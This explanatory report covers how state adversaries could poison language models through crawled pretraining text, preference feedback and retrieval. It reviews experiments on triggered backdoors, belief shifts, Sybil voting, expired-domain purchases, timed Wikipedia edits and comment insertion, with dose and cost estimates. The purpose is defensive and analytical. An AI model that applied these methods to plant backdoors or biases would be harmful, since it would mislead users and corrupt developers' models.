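# Defending AI training data and feedback channels against state adversaries

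## The three channels, the attackers and the terms

Data poisoning is the planting of material in a machine-learning model's training data so that the model later behaves as the planter wants. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, are vulnerable to it because they learn from text that strangers wrote. Developers first train them on a huge amount of text, mostly copied from the web, and then adjust them using people's ratings of answers. Many chatbots also search the web while they answer. A government that wants to change what a chatbot tells its users can therefore try to plant material in the copied text, the ratings or the search results. Planting a search result isn't strictly data poisoning, because it affects the chatbot's answer without training the model. But the same web page can be used to influence both training and search, and the same adversaries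 have reason to try both.

### Pretraining on crawled text

A language model is a large set of numbers, called weights, that a training program adjusts until the model predicts text well. In pretraining, the first and longest stage, the model predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) in a passage, and the program adjusts the weights slightly to make the correct token more likely. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), developers repeat this over billions or trillions of examples, for weeks or months. Nobody checks each statement in the text. A claim that appears in many passages becomes a likely continuation whether or not it is true.

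Most leading developers say little about their pretraining corpus, the text used at this stage. *Olmo 3* (2025), which documents a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, describes one in full. The team started with 104 snapshots of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, containing 252.6 billion documents. Simple rules to filter out spam sites, very short pages, repetitive text and languages other than English removed 84.6 per cent of the documents. Deleting exact and near duplicates reduced the rest to 9.7 billion. A classifier then scored each page for quality, and the team dropped many low-scoring pages and repeated some of the best up to seven times. Common Crawl supplied 76.1 per cent of the final 5.9 trillion tokens, and Wikipedia and Wikibooks together supplied 0.04 per cent.

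A poisoner who posts a million identical copies of an article may end up with only one in the final corpus, while a single page that reads like good explanatory prose may be counted several times. The inclusion probability of a planting attempt is the chance that it ends up in that corpus. An attacker can also test planted text before posting it. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) assumes an adversary who does this with publicly released filtering tools.

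Almost anyone can write to this channel. A site owner publishes pages, a volunteer edits Wikipedia, and a reader leaves a comment under someone else's article, which is the route that Graf and colleagues study. Common Crawl says its crawler favours pages close to the core of the web's network of links and obeys the files in which site owners tell crawlers to keep out. Reputable publishers are increasingly opting out, which a propaganda outlet has no reason to do. CNN, NBC and USA Today were among 20 publishers that had opted out of Common Crawl's archive by April 2026, according to Bloomberg's *News Organizations Push Back Against Web Archive Used For AI* (2026).

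Text planted in Common Crawl lasts a long time because the organization publishes a new snapshot of more than two billion pages about once a month and never alters the old ones. Its executive director, Skrenta (2025), explains in *Setting the Record Straight* that staff can leave a page out of later crawls and hide it from the public indexes, but cannot edit a published file without breaking its integrity. According to PPC Land's *Common Crawl defends archive practices amid deletion claims*, The New York Times asked in July 2023 for its articles to be removed, and reporters at The Atlantic later found many of them still in the archive. A planted page would persist in the same way. Similarly, Olmo 3's copy of Wikipedia dates from March 2023, so a false sentence present when the copy was made would remain in that corpus even if an editor deleted it from the article within the hour.

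Cleaning the corpus helps only models trained afterward. The sure way to remove the effects of planted text from a finished model is to retrain it without that text. Pretraining the larger Olmo 3 model took about 47 days, and the whole run would have cost about $2.75 million at market rates. Developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

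Researchers have looked for a cheaper method, called machine unlearning. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, want to reserve that term for methods that leave the repaired model approximately indistinguishable from one trained on the same dataset without the material to be removed. They argue that much of what is called unlearning only stops the model from outputting the material, and that a paraphrased question or a little further training can bring it back. Whether the developer removes the material or only suppresses it, they need a list of the planted documents, which the victim of a successful covert operation does not have.

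### Tuning on preference data

A freshly pretrained model continues text but does not reliably answer questions. Developers then train it on example conversations, followed by preference data, meaning records of which answer people preferred out of several, or whether they gave an answer a thumbs up or thumbs down. Two methods of using these records are common.

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the developer first trains a second model, the reward model, to predict the raters' choices. The reward model gives every answer a score $r$. Training fits the scores to the raters' recorded choices, assuming that a rater picks answer A over answer B with probability $1/(1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)})$, which is one half when the scores are equal and approaches 1 as A's lead grows. The language model then writes many answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes the high-scoring kinds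 of answer more likely. A false preference affects the language model indirectly, by distorting the reward model, which then scores thousands of answers that no rater saw.

Direct preference optimisation does not use a reward model. For each recorded pair of answers, it raises the probability of the preferred one relative to the rejected one, measuring both against a frozen copy of the model from before tuning. The model changes most in response to pairs it ranks the wrong way and little in response to pairs it already ranks correctly by a wide margin. A false preference acts directly on the model's weights, and its effect can extend to similar questions.

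This stage uses much less data than pretraining. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), which follows the Olmo 3 recipe, reports 150,000 pairs. About 30,000 of them draw on WildChat, a collection of conversations between members of the public and a chatbot, and 493 draw on OpenAssistant, a dataset written by volunteers. A single record therefore makes up a far larger share of the data than a single web page does in pretraining.

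Hired raters, volunteers and users can all write to this channel, though not equally. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) treats everything after pretraining as beyond the reach of ordinary web users. That assumption is fair for a paid labelling contract, but less fair for a chatbot's feedback button if the developer trains on the clicks, because anyone with an account can press it. Outsiders mostly do not know which developers train on these clicks or how much weight they give them.

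Where accounts are free, the obvious method is a Sybil attack, in which one party opens many accounts and poses as many people. For example, a single office could use 5,000 accounts to give a thumbs down to every answer that mentions a certain massacre. Each of those answers would get 5,000 votes from that office, even if every account were limited to one vote per answer.

Repair is easier here than in the pretraining corpus. The developer holds the click records and can usually see which account made each click, so staff can discard a suspect group of records and tune again from the pretrained model. All of Olmo 3's tuning stages together took about nine days. The planted preferences last until somebody notices them and makes this repair, or longer if the dataset is public and other developers have copied it.

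### Retrieval at the moment of answering

In retrieval, a model fetches web pages or documents while it answers, without any change to its weights. The system turns the user's question into search queries, a search engine returns a ranked list of pages, and the system copies passages from some of them into the model's input. The model then writes its answer from those passages.

Anyone who can publish a page and get a search engine to rank it can write to this channel. The page competes with hundreds of others on a well-covered subject, but it has little competition in a data void, a subject on which reliable sources have published little or nothing. Examples include an hour-old rumour and an accusation against a provincial official whom no serious newspaper has mentioned. An attacker can also create a data void by inventing a scandal with a distinctive name, because nobody else will have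 written about it. Researchers use the term LLM grooming for publishing large amounts of text in the hope that language models will learn or retrieve it. The usual example is the Pravda network, a large group of pro-Russian news sites.

A planted page can affect answers as soon as a search engine indexes it, whereas text meant for pretraining has no effect until the next model is trained. The page also stops working sooner, because the search company or the developer can block the site without retraining the model. The attacker can then put the same text on a new domain.

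### What a poisoner may want

A triggered backdoor is a planted behaviour that appears only when a chosen word or phrase is in the prompt. For example, an attacker could write forum posts in which the nonsense phrase "amber kettle nine" always precedes computer code that switches off a security check. Years later, an AI coding assistant trained on these posts could write the same unsafe code when a programmer's file contains the phrase. Everyone else who uses the assistant would find nothing wrong with it. Attackers could also use triggers to steal secrets. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reports concern among security staff at AI companies that poisoned models might gather or leak confidential research when triggered.

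A belief shift is a bias that an attacker plants in a model's ordinary answers on a subject, and it appears without a trigger. Suppose the invented republic of Norvania claims a neighbour's islands, and its ministries fill the web with essays on the islands' Norvanian past. A schoolchild abroad asks a chatbot trained on those essays who owns the islands, and reads that historians largely agree that Norvania does. Every user who asks can see these answers, but a tester would struggle to prove that anyone planted the bias, because honest sources also disagree and the model had to learn some answer.

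The remaining aim is to make the model less useful. A government that wants to suppress discussion of a wave of strikes might plant thousands of garbled pages about them, so that the model gives muddled answers on the subject and people stop asking. A developer's routine tests detect general damage to a model but might miss damage confined to one subject in one small language.

Papers classify these attacks differently. *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) separates attacks that degrade overall performance from backdoors that leave ordinary performance intact. Graf and colleagues separate attacks meant to reach the model's users from attacks meant to spoil the model itself. They count making the model respond to certain phrases with nonsense as spoiling it. Under the definitions used here, that is a triggered backdoor if the phrase is an arbitrary password,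 and damage to usefulness if the phrase is the name of the subject.

### State adversaries

RAND (2024), an American research organisation, published a measure of "well-resourced" in *Securing AI Model Weights*, a study of how to prevent the theft of a model's weights. The measure sorts operations, not countries, into five levels of operational capacity (OC).

| Level | People | Time | Budget | What they start with |
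|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1, amateurs | One, with limited expertise | Days | Up to $1,000 | Nothing |
| OC2, professional opportunists | One, broadly capable | Weeks | Up to $10,000 | Personal attack tools |
| OC3, crime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals | Months | Up to $1 million | Major attack infrastructure, or an insider's access |
| OC4, leading state groups | 100, from several professions | A year | Up to $10 million | Vast infrastructure, legal cover, interception of communications |
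| OC5, top-priority state operations | 1,000, years ahead of public knowledge | Years | Up to $1 billion | State infrastructure built up over decades |

A well-resourced state adversary is one that can mount operations at OC4 or OC5. OC4 operations are routine for the strongest countries, and RAND estimates that each of these countries can run more than 100 a year.

RAND built the scale for theft and expressly excluded training data poisoning, so applying it here takes some care. Poisoning web text doesn't require breaking in, so the rare software exploits that mark the top levels matter less, and staff, time and legal cover matter more. The budgets also buy more. If a domain name costs about ten dollars a year, an OC4 budget would rent a million of them for a year. An amateur at OC1 can post comments too, though, and the scale is little help in estimating how much better a state would do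 at that.

A commercial spammer has to earn more than the spam costs, so a defence that doubles the cost of each planted page can drive spammers out of business without catching any of them. A state does not need the income and can carry on at a loss. It can also wait for its planted pages to reach a model. Olmo 3, released in late 2025, was trained on crawls that ended in December 2024, and a government can afford to publish for years in the hope of reaching models that do not exist yet.

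States also have insiders. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list bribes, extortion, seduction and placing a candidate in a job among the ways to reach a company's secrets, and the same methods would reach a contractor's team of raters. Perhaps the largest difference is that a state can control its own media by law. A national news agency publishes thousands of articles a day under its own name, on an old and well-linked domain, and rules against fake accounts and spam don't apply to them. The state can also close independent newspapers, which leaves less competing text in its language and widens the data voids.

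States differ in their budgets and aims. RAND cites at least $3.7 billion for American military cyber operations in 2020, and an alleged $400 million to $800 million a year for North Korea's, which may come to a tenth or a fifth of that country's military budget. These figures cover hacking rather than persuasion, but they give a rough idea of how widely budgets vary. Aims vary at least as much. One government may want foreigners to admire it, another may only want them to distrust their own elections, and a third may care mainly about what its emigrants read. Some states don't need to poison a given model because its developer is within their borders and follows their instructions.

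### Platform integrity teams as a comparison

Social media companies have faced the same governments for longer than AI developers have. Their integrity teams use signs such as shared devices, payment details and posting times to find networks of accounts that work together and hide who runs them. Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, calls this coordinated inauthentic behaviour. The teams trace the operation behind the accounts, remove it and often publish a report on it. An influence operation is a covert, coordinated effort to sway opinion, often run or paid for by a state. Meta's *Security* page describes a policy of removing each network as a whole, because piecemeal removal makes it easier for the operators to return. The company has reported more than 200 takedowns since 2017, a count that includes espionage and organised harassment as well as influence operations. Related teams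 fight spam and the bulk creation of fake accounts.

That record is useful evidence because it covers years of contest with adversaries who adapted, and because poisoning also relies on easily produced text and false accounts. It applies best to preference data, where the AI developer, like a platform, runs the accounts and sees the logins. It applies much less well to pretraining, where whoever filters a web crawl sees text and an address but no device, payment or login. A post that a platform deletes can also remain in an archive. And a platform can reasonably count an operation as beaten when its posts reach no readers, but a crawler may still copy a page that no one has opened. The published record also includes only the operations that the companies caught.

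### When a defence scales

A defence scales if its measured effect holds as abuse grows, its cost grows more slowly than the abuse, and attackers do not recover from it quickly.

A defence's "effect" can mean the share of planted material it stops or the amount that gets past it. A filter that consistently stops 90 per cent of planted pages lets 100 through if the attacker sends 1,000, but 10,000 if the attacker sends 100,000. For pretraining, the amount is the better measure if an attack's success depends on the absolute number of planted documents, as it seemed to in an experiment that needed only 250 of them to create a backdoor. The number of removals measures neither share nor amount, because it rises both when a defence improves and when abuse increases.

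Human review tends to fail on cost. Ten analysts may vet new websites very well by hand, but if the number of new sites rises tenfold, the defender needs a hundred analysts, while the attacker only has to run a program for longer. Blocklists are cheap to maintain but weak on recovery, because an attacker can escape one by buying a new domain.

What counts as "soon" depends on the attacker and the channel. A spammer may give up after losing three weeks of income, but if a state's pages disappear for three weeks, they may still be back in time for the next monthly crawl.

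## Pretraining experiments: how much poisoned text is needed and how much gets through

To change a model by poisoning its pretraining corpus, an attacker must get enough planted documents into the corpus. Crawlers and filters discard most planted documents, so the attacker has to plant many more than the model will see. Researchers usually measure how much poison is needed and how much gets through in separate experiments. Some mix a known amount of poison into a corpus, pretrain a model on it from scratch and test what the model learned. Others run planted text through a copy of a developer's filters and count what is left. Researchers run both kinds of experiment on their own machines, because poison posted on the live web could end up in other people's models.

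### Poison as a share of the corpus

*Persistent Pre-training Poisoning of LLMs* (Zhang, Rando and colleagues, 2024) was the first study to test whether poison in pretraining data could survive the tuning that turns a model into a chatbot. The researchers pretrained models of five sizes, from 604 million to 7 billion parameters (another name for weights), on 100 billion tokens each, of which 0.1 per cent were poison. They then tuned every model on clean example conversations and clean preference data.

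Each poisoned model was poisoned to produce one of four behaviours. Three were backdoors, in which a trigger made the model write gibberish, repeat the private text in its prompt, or comply with harmful requests. The fourth was a belief shift, either a preference for one company's product over a rival's or a false comparison, such as that Mont Blanc is taller than Mount Everest.

The gibberish backdoor survived tuning best. Tuned models responded with gibberish to up to 100 per cent of prompts containing the trigger, and without the trigger they were indistinguishable from clean models. The backdoor that repeated private text also survived, and in models above 1 billion parameters it leaked more than a hand-written attack could extract from a clean model. The belief shift survived in that tuned models more often gave the attacker's preferred sentence a higher probability than its opposite.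 The backdoor for harmful requests did not survive. Its trigger made the models incoherent but no more likely to give unsafe answers, and Zhang and colleagues suspect the models were trained too briefly to learn anything so complicated.

The gibberish poison still worked when the dose was cut to 0.001 per cent of tokens. That is 1 million tokens in a corpus of 100 billion, but 59 million in one the size of Olmo 3's (5.9 trillion). If success depends on the share of poisoned text, developers get some protection by using more data. The experiment couldn't show whether the share or the number of poisoned documents matters, because every model's corpus was the same size, so a fixed share was also a fixed number of documents.

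### A fixed number of documents

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) separated the effect of the number of poisoned documents from the effect of their share of the corpus by keeping the number constant while the corpus grew. They pretrained 72 models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters on between 6 billion and 260 billion tokens. Half of the models got about 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule for making the best use of a training budget. The other half, which all had 600 million or 2 billion parameters, got half or double that amount. Each corpus contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random positions, and the team trained three models for each combination of model size, corpus size and number of poisoned documents.

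The planted behaviour was again gibberish after a trigger, which the researchers chose because they could measure it as soon as pretraining ended. They scored the models' output by its perplexity, which is low for text that a language model can easily predict and high for random text. They counted an attack as successful if perplexity rose by more than 50 when the trigger was present.

One hundred poisoned documents did not produce a working backdoor, but 250 did at every model size, raising perplexity by more than 200. Those 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which was 0.0035 per cent of the standard corpus for the smallest model and 0.00016 per cent for the largest. The effect was similar in both models, even though the poisoned share was about 20 times smaller for the largest. Models of different sizes also acquired the backdoor at a similar stage of training, when they had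 seen similar numbers of poisoned documents but very different amounts of clean text.

A likely reason is that clean text does little to weaken a triggered backdoor. Each poisoned document strengthens the link between the trigger and the gibberish, and almost no clean document contains the trigger, so the model isn't trained to follow it with ordinary text. Souly and colleagues also point out that larger models learn from fewer examples, which may offset any dilution.

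In smaller experiments, the team taught a partly trained model of 6.9 billion parameters to switch from English to German after a trigger. Success again depended on the number of poisoned examples the model had seen, even though their share of the new training data ranged from 0.1 to 5 per cent. A training program adjusts the model's weights after each batch of examples, and when the team packed many poisoned examples into the same batch, the model needed more of them in total. They suspect that the model needs a certain number of separate adjustments to learn the behaviour. A few hundred documents scattered at random through a huge corpus would nearly all fall in different batches, so an attacker would need fewer of them than if they were clustered together.

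The number of poisoned examples also mattered in fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on a smaller dataset. The team fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, to obey harmful requests that came with a trigger. Raising the clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000 made little difference to the number of poisoned examples needed.

These results are strong evidence within the range the team tested, but developers now train much larger models on much more text. The largest corpus was less than a twentieth the size of Olmo 3's, and leading models have far more parameters than the 13 billion of the largest model tested. The team did not check whether 250 poisoned documents still have any effect after a developer has tuned the model. When they continued training the German-switching model on only clean text, the backdoor slowly weakened. Anthropic, the AI company that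 ran the study with the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, limits the finding to "simple backdoors designed to trigger low-stakes behaviors".

### Harder behaviours and smaller models

The main experiments of 2026 planted more complicated behaviours, mostly in agents, which are models that carry out tasks by running commands and calling other software. The experiments did not extend the result to larger models.

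*SilentCall* (2026) reports 161 attempts to fine-tune a hidden action into an agent of 4 billion parameters, using between 25 and 3,181 poisoned examples. It counted a backdoor as installed if it worked at least 90 per cent of the time. No attempt with fewer than 750 poisoned examples met that standard, even when they made up almost half of the data, but attempts with about 1,000 or more commonly did. The number of poisoned examples again decided the outcome, but more were needed than for gibberish in pretraining. Fine-tuning and pretraining differ in too many ways to tell from these thresholds how much of the increase came from the harder behaviour.

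*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* follows poison from pretraining through a complete, clean tuning process, which Souly and colleagues did not do. The researchers trained models with 0.6 billion, 1.7 billion and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each. The planted behaviour was to issue a command that would run the attacker's code. The researchers gave each agent 32 attempts at every test prompt and counted the attack as successful if the command appeared at least once.

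With poison at 0.1 per cent of tokens, the largest agent issued the command on 92.7 per cent of prompts when the trigger was text that occurs naturally in a user's request, compared with 10.5 per cent when it was an unusual string. Larger models were more vulnerable. With the natural trigger, the success rate rose from 13.1 per cent in the smallest model to 51.9 per cent in the middle one. The poisoning was not detectable from the agents' ordinary test scores.

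A much smaller dose of 2,500 documents, tested in one training run with the unusual string, produced the command on only 1.4 per cent of prompts. This dose was ten times what the gibberish backdoor needed, and clean tuning left very little of the effect. The figure of 250 documents is therefore a poor guide to what an attacker would need for a useful backdoor in a finished product. But success was still rising with model size when the experiment reached its budget limit, so the same 2,500 documents might do more in a model a hundred times larger, though nobody has published a test of that.

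Finding such documents may also take more than a search for the planted response. In *Winter Soldier*, Bouaziz (2026) taught language models a secret that appeared nowhere in the training data. The poison made up less than 0.005 per cent of the tokens and did not lower the models' benchmark scores.

### When clean data strengthens poison

In the experiments so far, clean data either had little effect on a backdoor or slowly weakened it. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) reports cases in which the backdoor appears only because of the clean data.

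In the main experiment, the researchers told a copy of Qwen3-8B, an open model, to answer only in German, and had it write lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German words, but a model can pick up habits from the output of an identical copy through patterns too faint for a reader to notice. The researchers fine-tuned a fresh copy on 5,000 of these lists, and it never answered in German. They then mixed the same 5,000 lists with 100,000 ordinary lists written for other users. The resulting model answered Michael in German 72 per cent of the time and everyone else in English.

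Longer training did not explain the difference, because the same number of training steps on the poisoned lists alone produced no German. Using twenty times as many poisoned lists, with no clean ones, helped little and produced German at a rate of at most 4 per cent.

Clarke and colleagues explain this by noting that Michael's name and the number task always occur together in the poisoned lists, so the examples don't show which of them goes with German. The model tends to associate German with the task, which is the more prominent feature. The habit then stays hidden because people don't ask for lists of numbers in ordinary conversation. Clean lists show the task without German, so only the name still predicts it.

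A simple statistical model makes the argument precise. Let $n_p$ be the number of poisoned examples and $n_c$ the number of clean ones, and let $q$ measure how closely the clean examples resemble the poisoned ones, from 0 to 1. The fraction of the planted behaviour that appears when the trigger is present is

$$L = \frac{1}{1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q\,n_c)}$$

where $a$ and $c$ are constants for how strongly the model resists linking the behaviour to the task and to the trigger. For illustration, the paper uses $a = 50$ and $c = 1{,}500$. With 5,000 poisoned examples and no clean ones, $L$ is about 0.03. Adding 100,000 closely matched clean examples raises it to 0.76. However much clean data there is, $L$ cannot exceed $1/(1 + c/n_p)$, so a minimum amount of poison is still necessary. In the experiment, that minimum was about 500 examples.

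The effect also occurs when the pattern is visible. The team trained models to answer Michael with bird names that have fallen out of use since the 1830s. When they added clean examples with modern names, Qwen3-8B talked to Michael like someone from the nineteenth century in 71.9 per cent of answers, up from 8.1 per cent. General instruction data had no such effect in either experiment. This fits the explanation, because general data provides no contrast with the poisoned task.

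The team fine-tuned two small models and did not test pretraining. A pretraining corpus is already almost entirely clean text, and Souly and colleagues saw no benefit to the attacker from adding more. The finding matters more for data testing. A developer might train a small model on a suspicious batch, see nothing unusual and approve the batch, even though it would create a backdoor once mixed with similar clean material.

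### General damage

Some attackers may want to make the whole model worse, without any trigger. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, measured this by pretraining pairs of models that differed only in whether part of the corpus was poisoned. They compared the perplexity $P$ that the two models assigned to clean text, where a higher value means worse predictions. The relative damage was

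$$\Delta = \frac{P_{\text{poisoned}}}{P_{\text{clean}}} - 1 \approx C\,\varepsilon^{a}$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the poisoned share of the tokens and $C$ and $a$ are constants estimated from the results (this $a$ has nothing to do with the one in the previous formula).

The standard mathematics predicts $a = 2$. A small share of poison shifts the weights by an amount proportional to $\varepsilon$. Because the clean model is at a smooth minimum of the error, that shift raises the error in proportion to $\varepsilon^2$, so halving the poison would cut the damage to a quarter. The measured exponent, however, was not a whole number. Halder and colleagues show that this can happen when the model has to learn much of what it needs from rare examples, because a model that learns more from unusual examples is also more affected by the poison.

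Both $C$ and $a$ grew with model size. A larger $C$ means more damage, but a larger $a$ means the damage shrinks faster as the poisoned share falls, so larger models are not clearly more vulnerable to very small doses. The poisoned shares in these experiments were larger than in the backdoor studies. An attacker with a few hundred documents could probably install a simple backdoor in a model trained on a large corpus, but could not noticeably degrade the model's overall performance.

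### Bought domains and timed edits

All of these experiments assume that the poison is already in the training data. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) describes two ways an outsider could put it there.

The first route used expired web domains. Publishers of large image collections often release only a list of web addresses and captions, so users download the images from the original sites. If one of those sites' domains expires, someone else can buy it and serve different images to anyone who downloads the collection later. The team estimated that $60 a year would have bought control of 0.01 per cent of the images in LAION-400M or COYO-700M, two widely used collections. COYO-700M was vulnerable on the day of its release because it had taken almost a year to build and some of the domains had already expired.

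The team bought several expired domains and logged the requests sent to them for six months, without serving any images. They counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned. They then simulated an attack by replacing 1,000 images, or 0.00025 per cent, in their own copy of LAION-400M. The model trained on it misclassified a chosen picture in 60 per cent of trials. They searched two collections for signs of an earlier attack of this kind and found none. Six of the collections now come with cryptographic hashes, which can be used to detect changed images.

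This trick doesn't work on Common Crawl's existing snapshots, because developers download the stored pages rather than a list of addresses. But someone who buys an expired domain could still publish new text there that the next crawl might collect.

The second route used Wikipedia, which forbids crawling its live site and instead offers complete copies twice a month. The copying program went through the articles in a fixed order at a steady speed, so an outsider could usually predict to within half an hour when it would reach a given article. If someone added a false sentence shortly beforehand, the program could copy it before an editor removed it. Carlini and colleagues made no edits themselves, but compared these predictions with the time editors had taken to undo bad edits. They estimated that an attacker could get false text into 6.5 per cent of English articles. The estimates for other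 languages ranged from 0.95 to 25.3 per cent, with a median of 8.2. Editing is free, but Wikipedia limits how fast people can edit and blocks abusive accounts. The estimates don't account for these defences, which the team expected would keep a real attacker's success rate well below the estimated figures.

The importance of the 6.5 per cent figure depends on whether an attacker needs to poison a certain share of the corpus or a certain number of documents. Zhang and colleagues used the figure to argue that poisoning 0.1 per cent of a corpus was realistic. Wikipedia supplied 4.3 per cent of the data for an earlier OLMo model, so 6.5 per cent of Wikipedia was more than 0.2 per cent of the corpus. In Olmo 3, Wikipedia and Wikibooks together supply 0.04 per cent of tokens, so the same attack would reach less than 0.003 per cent. But English Wikipedia has more than six million articles, and 6.5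 per cent of them is about 400,000 documents. If an attacker needs only 250 documents, adding more web text to the corpus does not make the attack harder.

### From comment boxes to the corpus

Most of a modern corpus comes from ordinary websites that an attacker does not own. Graf and colleagues estimated the inclusion probability for one way onto those sites, which is to post comments under other people's pages. They multiplied three probabilities:

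$$P(\text{included}) = P(\text{page has comments}) \times P(\text{comment extracted}) \times P(\text{page passes filters})$$

For the first, they searched 181,857 pages from a December 2025 Common Crawl snapshot and found comment sections on 3.4 per cent. They replaced comments in the saved pages with their own test comments, without posting anything online. The test comments were questions and answers averaging 37.5 words.

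The second probability is that a comment survives text extraction, in which a program strips menus, advertisements and code from a page and keeps the words. Extraction kept 71.9 per cent of the test comments.

The remaining pages then went through the filters used for Olmo 3. Rules about length, repetition and odd symbols let through 28.8 per cent. The language filter passed 40.4 per cent of those, and the quality classifier passed 47.1 per cent of what was left. Together that comes to 5.5 per cent. Removing duplicates made no further difference. The full calculation is

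$$0.034 \times 0.719 \times 0.055 \approx 0.0013$$

or about 0.13 per cent. An attacker who wanted 250 poisoned pages in the corpus would have to try about $250 / 0.0013$, or 190,000 pages. On most of them there would be nowhere to comment, so the number of comments actually posted would be closer to 6,300.

The filters did not seem to react much to the planted text. Of the pages containing it, 5.5 per cent passed, compared with 7.2 per cent of pages with their original comments. The researchers also had a language model rewrite the planted comments over several rounds, using feedback from the filters, but survival did not rise significantly. These filters score a page as a whole, so whether a short comment survives depends mostly on the article above it. Polishing the comment therefore does little to help an attacker, but the filters also give developers little protection against planted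 comments.

The estimate of 190,000 pages is probably too low for a real attack. In a larger sample, only about 23 per cent of the pages with comments accepted them from people without an account. If an attacker used only those pages, and they survived the later steps at the same rate, the inclusion probability would fall to about 0.03 per cent and the number of pages to try would rise to about 820,000. The simulation also left out moderators and spam filters, which would remove some comments before a crawler arrived.

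It is also unproven that 250 comments of 37.5 words each would create a backdoor. The poisoned documents in the experiment by Souly and colleagues averaged 1,680 tokens, whereas a comment of that length is perhaps 50 tokens in the middle of somebody else's page. Even if the requirement were several times larger, a state that can automate the posting and register accounts could still meet it. A government can also publish on its own sites instead of posting comments, and researchers have found state-written text in Common Crawl.

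Buying advertisements failed as a way to get text into Common Crawl, although anyone can use an automated exchange to place them on many sites at once. The exchange chooses an advertisement only when a reader's browser opens the page and runs its code. Common Crawl saves the page without running that code, so the ad slot is empty in its copy. Graf and colleagues found no text advertisements in more than a million ad slots.

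They then opened 10,000 pages in a program that does run the code. Most slots now filled, but about three quarters of them showed the advertisement in a sealed frame, a separate document that the surrounding page cannot read, and text extraction skipped these frames. A few slots contained readable text, but it was all either Google's automatic topic suggestions or stray code, and an advertiser controls neither.

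After filtering, some developers use a language model to rewrite web pages in cleaner prose. This removes backdoor triggers much more often than it removes text meant to shift a model's beliefs. In a test with OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, random characters survived rewriting in 1.2 per cent of documents, and the trigger of a backdoor for harmful requests survived in 6.7 per cent. Claims that one company was better than another survived in 65.3 per cent, because they were already ordinary sentences and a faithful paraphrase keeps their meaning.

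### How much of a planted preference remains

A claim that reaches the corpus may not influence the finished model. Graf and colleagues tested whether it does, using three pairs of rival companies that Zhang and colleagues had used: Citroën and Renault, Boeing and Airbus, and Pfizer and Moderna. For each pair, they wrote short questions with answers that favoured the first company, then mixed repeated copies of 40 of these into the pretraining data until the copies made up a set share of the tokens.

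They pretrained models of five sizes, from 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters, and then tuned them on clean conversations from the Olmo 3 project. They scored each model on 20 new question-and-answer pairs by how often it gave the answer favouring the first company a higher probability than the same answer with the names swapped. A neutral model would score about 50 per cent. The table shows how many percentage points higher each poisoned model scored than a clean model of the same size, before and after tuning.

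| Parameters | Before, 0.001% poison | Before, 0.01% | Before, 0.1% | After, 0.001% poison | After, 0.01% | After, 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 3.0 | 9.5 | 18.6 | 1.8 | 5.5 | 7.4 |
| 150 million | 4.7 | 16.0 | 20.1 | 3.1 | 5.3 | 5.6 |
| 260 million | 6.5 | 15.1 | 19.6 | 4.2 | 2.9 | 4.9 |
| 709 million | 11.1 | 17.6 | 20.7 | 1.5 | 2.7 | 0.9 |
| 1.3 billion | 11.2 | 18.7 | 19.0 | 2.3 | 3.3 | 2.6 |

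At 1.3 billion parameters and 0.1 per cent poison, the score rose from 52.5 to 71.5 per cent before tuning, a lean of 19 points, but only 2.6 points of that remained after tuning. The smallest model kept about 40 per cent of its lean, and the two largest kept less than 15 per cent. In the largest model, a hundred times more poison made almost no difference to the lean that remained after tuning, which suggests that the remaining two or three points may be partly noise. When the researchers removed the labels marking the planted text as a question and answer, as a careful attacker might, none of the largest model's lean remained after tuning.

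This is the opposite of the trend in the agent experiments, where larger models retained a triggered backdoor better. A possible explanation is that tuning on ordinary conversations changes a model's answers to ordinary questions, including questions about cars, but doesn't change its response to a trigger that the conversations don't contain. Graf and colleagues did not test this.

Graf and colleagues' result is also hard to reconcile with Zhang and colleagues' earlier finding that belief shifts survive tuning in models of up to 7 billion parameters. Zhang's team tried 100 comparisons and Graf's tried three, and the two teams tuned their models on different conversations, so either difference could explain the discrepancy. Both teams compared the probabilities that models assigned to prewritten sentences, rather than judging answers the models wrote freely. A shift of a few points on that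 measure might be too small for a user to notice, or it might change which of two closely matched options the model favors.

Graf and colleagues set the dose as a share of tokens, but the lean before tuning seems to follow the amount of poison, much as a backdoor does. Each corpus contained about 40 tokens per parameter, so the same share meant more poison for a larger model. At a share of 0.01 per cent, the smallest model was trained on about 260,000 poisoned tokens and leaned by 9.5 points before tuning. The 709-million-parameter model was trained on a similar amount, about 284,000 tokens, at a tenth of that share, and leaned by 11.1 points. At roughly 2.7 million poisoned tokens, the two models leaned by 18.6 and 17.6 points. The evidence is only suggestive, because the two models also differed in size.

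An attacker using comments would need far more of them if a belief shift depends on the share of poisoned tokens rather than the number. If it requires 0.1 per cent of all tokens, a corpus as large as Olmo 3's would need 5.9 billion poisoned tokens, or about 118 million comments of 50 tokens each. At an inclusion probability of 0.13 per cent, the attacker would have to try about 90 billion pages, more than 40 times the two billion or so in a Common Crawl snapshot. If the shift depends on the number of tokens, the 284,000 that produced a lean of 11 points would fit in fewer than 6,000 comments, and placing them would take a little over 4 million attempts. No one has tested belief shifts as Souly and colleagues tested gibberish, with a fixed number of documents and a growing corpus. A simple triggered backdoor took 250 documents at every size they tried, whereas the planted preferences, even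 at 0.1 per cent of tokens, mostly disappeared once the developer tuned the model.

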